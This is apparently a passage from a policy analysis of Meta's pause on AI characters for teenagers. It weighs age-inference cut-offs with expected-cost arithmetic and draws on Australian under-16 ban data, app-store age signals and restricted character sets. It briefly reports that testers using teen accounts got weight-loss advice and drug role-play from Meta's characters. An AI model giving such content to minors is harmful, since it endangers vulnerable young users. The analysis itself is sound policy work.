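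A device match is weak evidence that an account belongs to a teen, because families share phones and tablets. Suppose 100 accounts with adult birthdays share a device with a known teen's account, and 30 of them are teens' second accounts while 70 belong to parents and older siblings. Each account then has a 30% chance of being a teen's. Meta would remove the characters from all 100 under either of the illustrative cut-offs, but from none under an 80% cut-off. A feature-level ban with a low cut-off can therefore use links too weak to justify restricting a whole account.

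EFF speculates that Meta might also treat someone as an adult because she is married to a user whose age it has already established.

Linking does not stop a teenager from borrowing an adult's account. The settlement's other countermeasure is a repeat check, which Meta must request when an adult account shows signs that the user tricked an earlier check. Australian experience suggests that the kind of check matters more than the number of checks. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a March compliance update from the regulator eSafety, gives the example of Jo, a 15-year-old whom facial age estimation judges to be over 16. Jo's father reports the account, the platform asks for another check, and Jo passes again by choosing the same method.

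eSafety wants platforms to move such users to stronger evidence, such as a bank or identity check. It also found platforms that allowed ten or more attempts at one method, when good practice is no more than five. The settlement's limits on attempts are much closer to that recommendation.

### The assistant and other companies' chatbots

Even if Meta knew every user's age, teenagers could still have conversations like those the pause is meant to stop. They keep access to Meta's AI assistant, and a general-purpose chatbot can play a character when asked. A 15-year-old whose age Meta has identified correctly might ask it to be a pirate for a history project, or a friend who remembers what happened at school. Meta told Engadget that the assistant already has "age-appropriate protections in place", and how far such a conversation can go depends on those protections rather than on the pause.

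A weakness of the pause is that it removes only what Meta lists as AI characters, while the worry is about a kind of conversation that teens can also have with Meta's AI assistant. Better age inference would put more teens under the assistant's teen rules, but only changes to those rules can make the assistant less of a companion.

Teens can also switch to another company's app. "When teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another," Meta said when it announced the settlement. The point is reasonable, though Meta had an interest in making it because it was pressing TikTok and YouTube to accept the same terms.

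Character.AI, one of the more obvious alternatives, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025, a few months before Meta's pause. The news agency UNB describes the change as a ban on teen access. Although Character.AI formally removed only one feature, talking to characters is the main reason to use the service, so an adult whom it misflags loses most of what she came for. If her loss is 6 on the scale used above instead of 1, and the harm of missing a teen is still 19, the cut-off rises from 5% to 24%. Meta can justify acting on weaker suspicion than Character.AI can, because its misflagged users still have Instagram.

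Substitutes also affect where Meta should set its own cut-off. Suppose a share s of the teens whom Meta blocks find an equally risky conversation elsewhere. Blocking then prevents only (1 − s) × M, and the rule becomes

p > C ÷ (C + (1 − s) × M)

With M at 19 times C, the cut-off is 5% if no blocked teens find a substitute, 9.5% if half do and 34% if nine in ten do. If teens are leaving for equally bad chatbots, there is less reason to block doubtful accounts, because adults lose as much as before and fewer teens benefit. A company or regulator that sees the ban leaking will nevertheless be tempted to block more of them.

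### What Australia found after banning under-16s

Australia has the best evidence on what happens when platforms must find young users who may have lied about their age. Its ban took effect on 10 December 2025. According to eSafety's March update, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and stopped more than 300,000 others by early March. eSafety warns that the figures count accounts, not people, and that some of the accounts were inactive.

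The surveys show a much smaller change:

| Who answered | Measure | Before the ban | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds, early 2026 | Child has an account | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Children, March 2026 | Has an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children, March 2026 | Uses a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The children's answers come from an evaluation eSafety published in July. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) gives the follow-up sample as 803 children aged 10 to 15. Parents reported a steeper fall than the children. The age ranges differ, but eSafety also found that parents of girls and of 10- to 12-year-olds had become less aware of their children's social media use. The children's figures are therefore probably more accurate.

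In the parents' survey, 69.1% of parents whose child had an Instagram account before the ban said the child still had one. For Facebook the share was 63.6%. Two-thirds of parents whose child still had an account on any platform said the platform had not yet asked for proof of age, which was the most common explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026), a Reuters story about the July evaluation, names YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, but not Instagram or Facebook, as platforms where account ownership fell significantly.

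AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports similar results from a survey by the data company Pureprofile. Only 31% of the children surveyed had ever been asked for a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. Roughly 15% of all the children therefore got past a scan, while 69% never had to take one, so the platforms missed far more children by not suspecting them than by misjudging their age from a scan.

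eSafety's account of the inference models helps to explain this. Some platforms used none for the ban, some relied on very few signals, and some had models that seemed to need months, not weeks, to produce a high-confidence flag. Meanwhile eSafety saw no widespread problem of platforms blocking people who were 16 or over. Platforms that wait for high confidence will miss many children and bother few adults, which is roughly what happened. They had some reason to wait, because a wrong decision would cost somebody a whole account.

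A feature-level ban weakens that reason. If a model needs four months of activity to estimate a 90% chance that a 14-year-old user is a minor, its estimate may reach 10% within days. Meta could withhold the characters at that point and leave the rest of her account unchanged until it has more evidence.

Meta's enforcement in Australia has grown since the surveys. By 30 November 2026, it had restricted 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts there, about three times the number in the initial rollout, according to GeekRadar's *Meta blocked access to 1.5 million accounts under Australia’s under-16 rule* (2026). The March figures may therefore understate how many children Meta now finds. But the total may count the same child several times if she opens a new account each time Meta closes one.

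The Australian government has also put more pressure on platforms. *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push* (McConvey, 2026) describes new investigative powers and a doubling of civil penalties, whose previous maximum was A$49.5 million. In October, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the government planned to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube for alleged noncompliance. The pause on AI characters is Meta's own policy, so Meta can't be fined for failing to identify a teenager under it.

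However, Australian children had more to gain from getting around their country's social media ban than teenagers have from getting around Meta's pause. Children use Instagram to keep in touch with friends, whereas a teenager who loses an AI character may not mind much and watch videos instead. For that reason alone, a smaller share of teenagers could evade the pause, though probably not among those most attached to a character.

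The ban also offers a weak test of whether restricted children turn to chatbots. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reported no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. Most of the children were still on social media, so few needed a replacement. However, Pureprofile found children switching to YouTube Kids and Discord.

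### Proof of age before the first chat

Meta could ask people to prove they are adults the first time they open an AI character, instead of inferring their age. This would affect far fewer users than age checks across Instagram, because people who never use the characters would never be asked. It would also catch teens with new accounts, which inference mostly can't do.

The loss of privacy is the most serious problem. EFF's (2026) objection to the settlement's age checks is stronger here, because some adults tell characters things they would tell nobody else. A woman who talks to a character about leaving her husband may not want her passport linked to that account.

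An outside company could check the document and tell Meta only that the user is an adult, and Meta could skip the request for accounts that almost certainly belong to adults. That would satisfy many people, but not someone who wants no record at all, and it wouldn't help a 19-year-old without documents. Still, a request for proof burdens most adults less than a block does. If the burden is a quarter as large and the check stops every teen, then under the 19-to-1 illustration, Meta would ask for proof from anyone with more than about a 1.3% chance of being a teen.

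The check would have to work well. The settlement depends on age and parent checks that "nobody has figured out how to make work", according to Citizen Digital's *Meta's teen safety deal runs into an unsolved problem* (2026), an AFP report. That is overstated for document checks, but fair for selfie checks of people near the age limit.

### Age signals from Apple and Google

Google could pass on an age range from Android phones, as Apple already does from iPhones. Meta wants laws requiring app stores to verify ages and get a parent's approval before a teen downloads an app.

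But the signal describes whoever the phone was set up for, and many teens have a parent's old phone or one that nobody registered as a child's. As an invented example, suppose 60% of teens with adult birthdays have a phone that reports them as under 18, and so do 0.5% of adults, because of shared or second-hand phones. If teens hold 2% of these accounts, an under-18 signal raises the chance that the user is a teen from 2% to 71%, while the lack of one lowers it only to 0.8%. Meta would then have a very good reason to block an account with an under-18 signal, but little reason to clear an account without one, and it would still need inference to look for the other 40% of teens.

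Critics can also point out that Meta is asking Apple and Google to do work that it would otherwise have to do itself, but the signal may still be useful because a parent who sets up a phone generally knows how old the child is. eSafety lists Apple's signal among the steps platforms could take. In March it complained that some platforms, which it did not name, had not adopted the available signals, even though some had spent years urging app stores to do more about age.

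### Safer characters when the age is uncertain

Meta could also give every user of uncertain age a restricted set of characters, with no romance and stricter handling of self-harm and eating disorders. An adult wrongly flagged as a teen would keep her running coach character. Teens the system had failed to identify would lose access to the adult personas if they were in the uncertain group.

On the same scale as before, suppose the restricted set costs an adult 0.2, compared with 1 for losing the characters altogether, and reduces the harm to a teen from 19 to 9. The choice with the lowest expected cost then depends on the probability that the user is a teen:

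| Chance that the user is a teen | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 2% | All characters |
| About 2% to 8% | Restricted characters |
| Above about 8% | No characters |

A restricted set of characters that leaves almost half the harm in place is still useful here, but only for a fairly narrow band of accounts. Safer restricted characters would widen that band.

Meta's own record is the argument against this option. Common Sense Media's testers used accounts with teen ages and still got weight-loss advice and role-play about drugs, so a label such as "teen-safe" doesn't prove that a character is safe. Limits on subjects also may not prevent a lonely teen from becoming attached to a character that only discusses football. The experts ABC News consulted said the settlement's protections can't easily carry over to AI because young people use it differently from social media. A time limit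 or a hidden like count doesn't change what a chatbot writes.

Teenagers whom Meta mistakes for adults today get the adult characters, so the restricted set of characters only has to be safer than those. Meta could have outside testers try to get around the set's restrictions before release, and publish how often they succeed.

While the pause lasts, a teen who gives her real birthday gets no characters, but one who lies well enough to leave Meta unsure of her age would get the restricted ones. Meta could remove that reward for lying by offering the restricted set to known teens as well, with the parental controls it promised in October 2025. That would end the pause, and a mistake about someone's age would then determine which characters they get instead of whether they get any.
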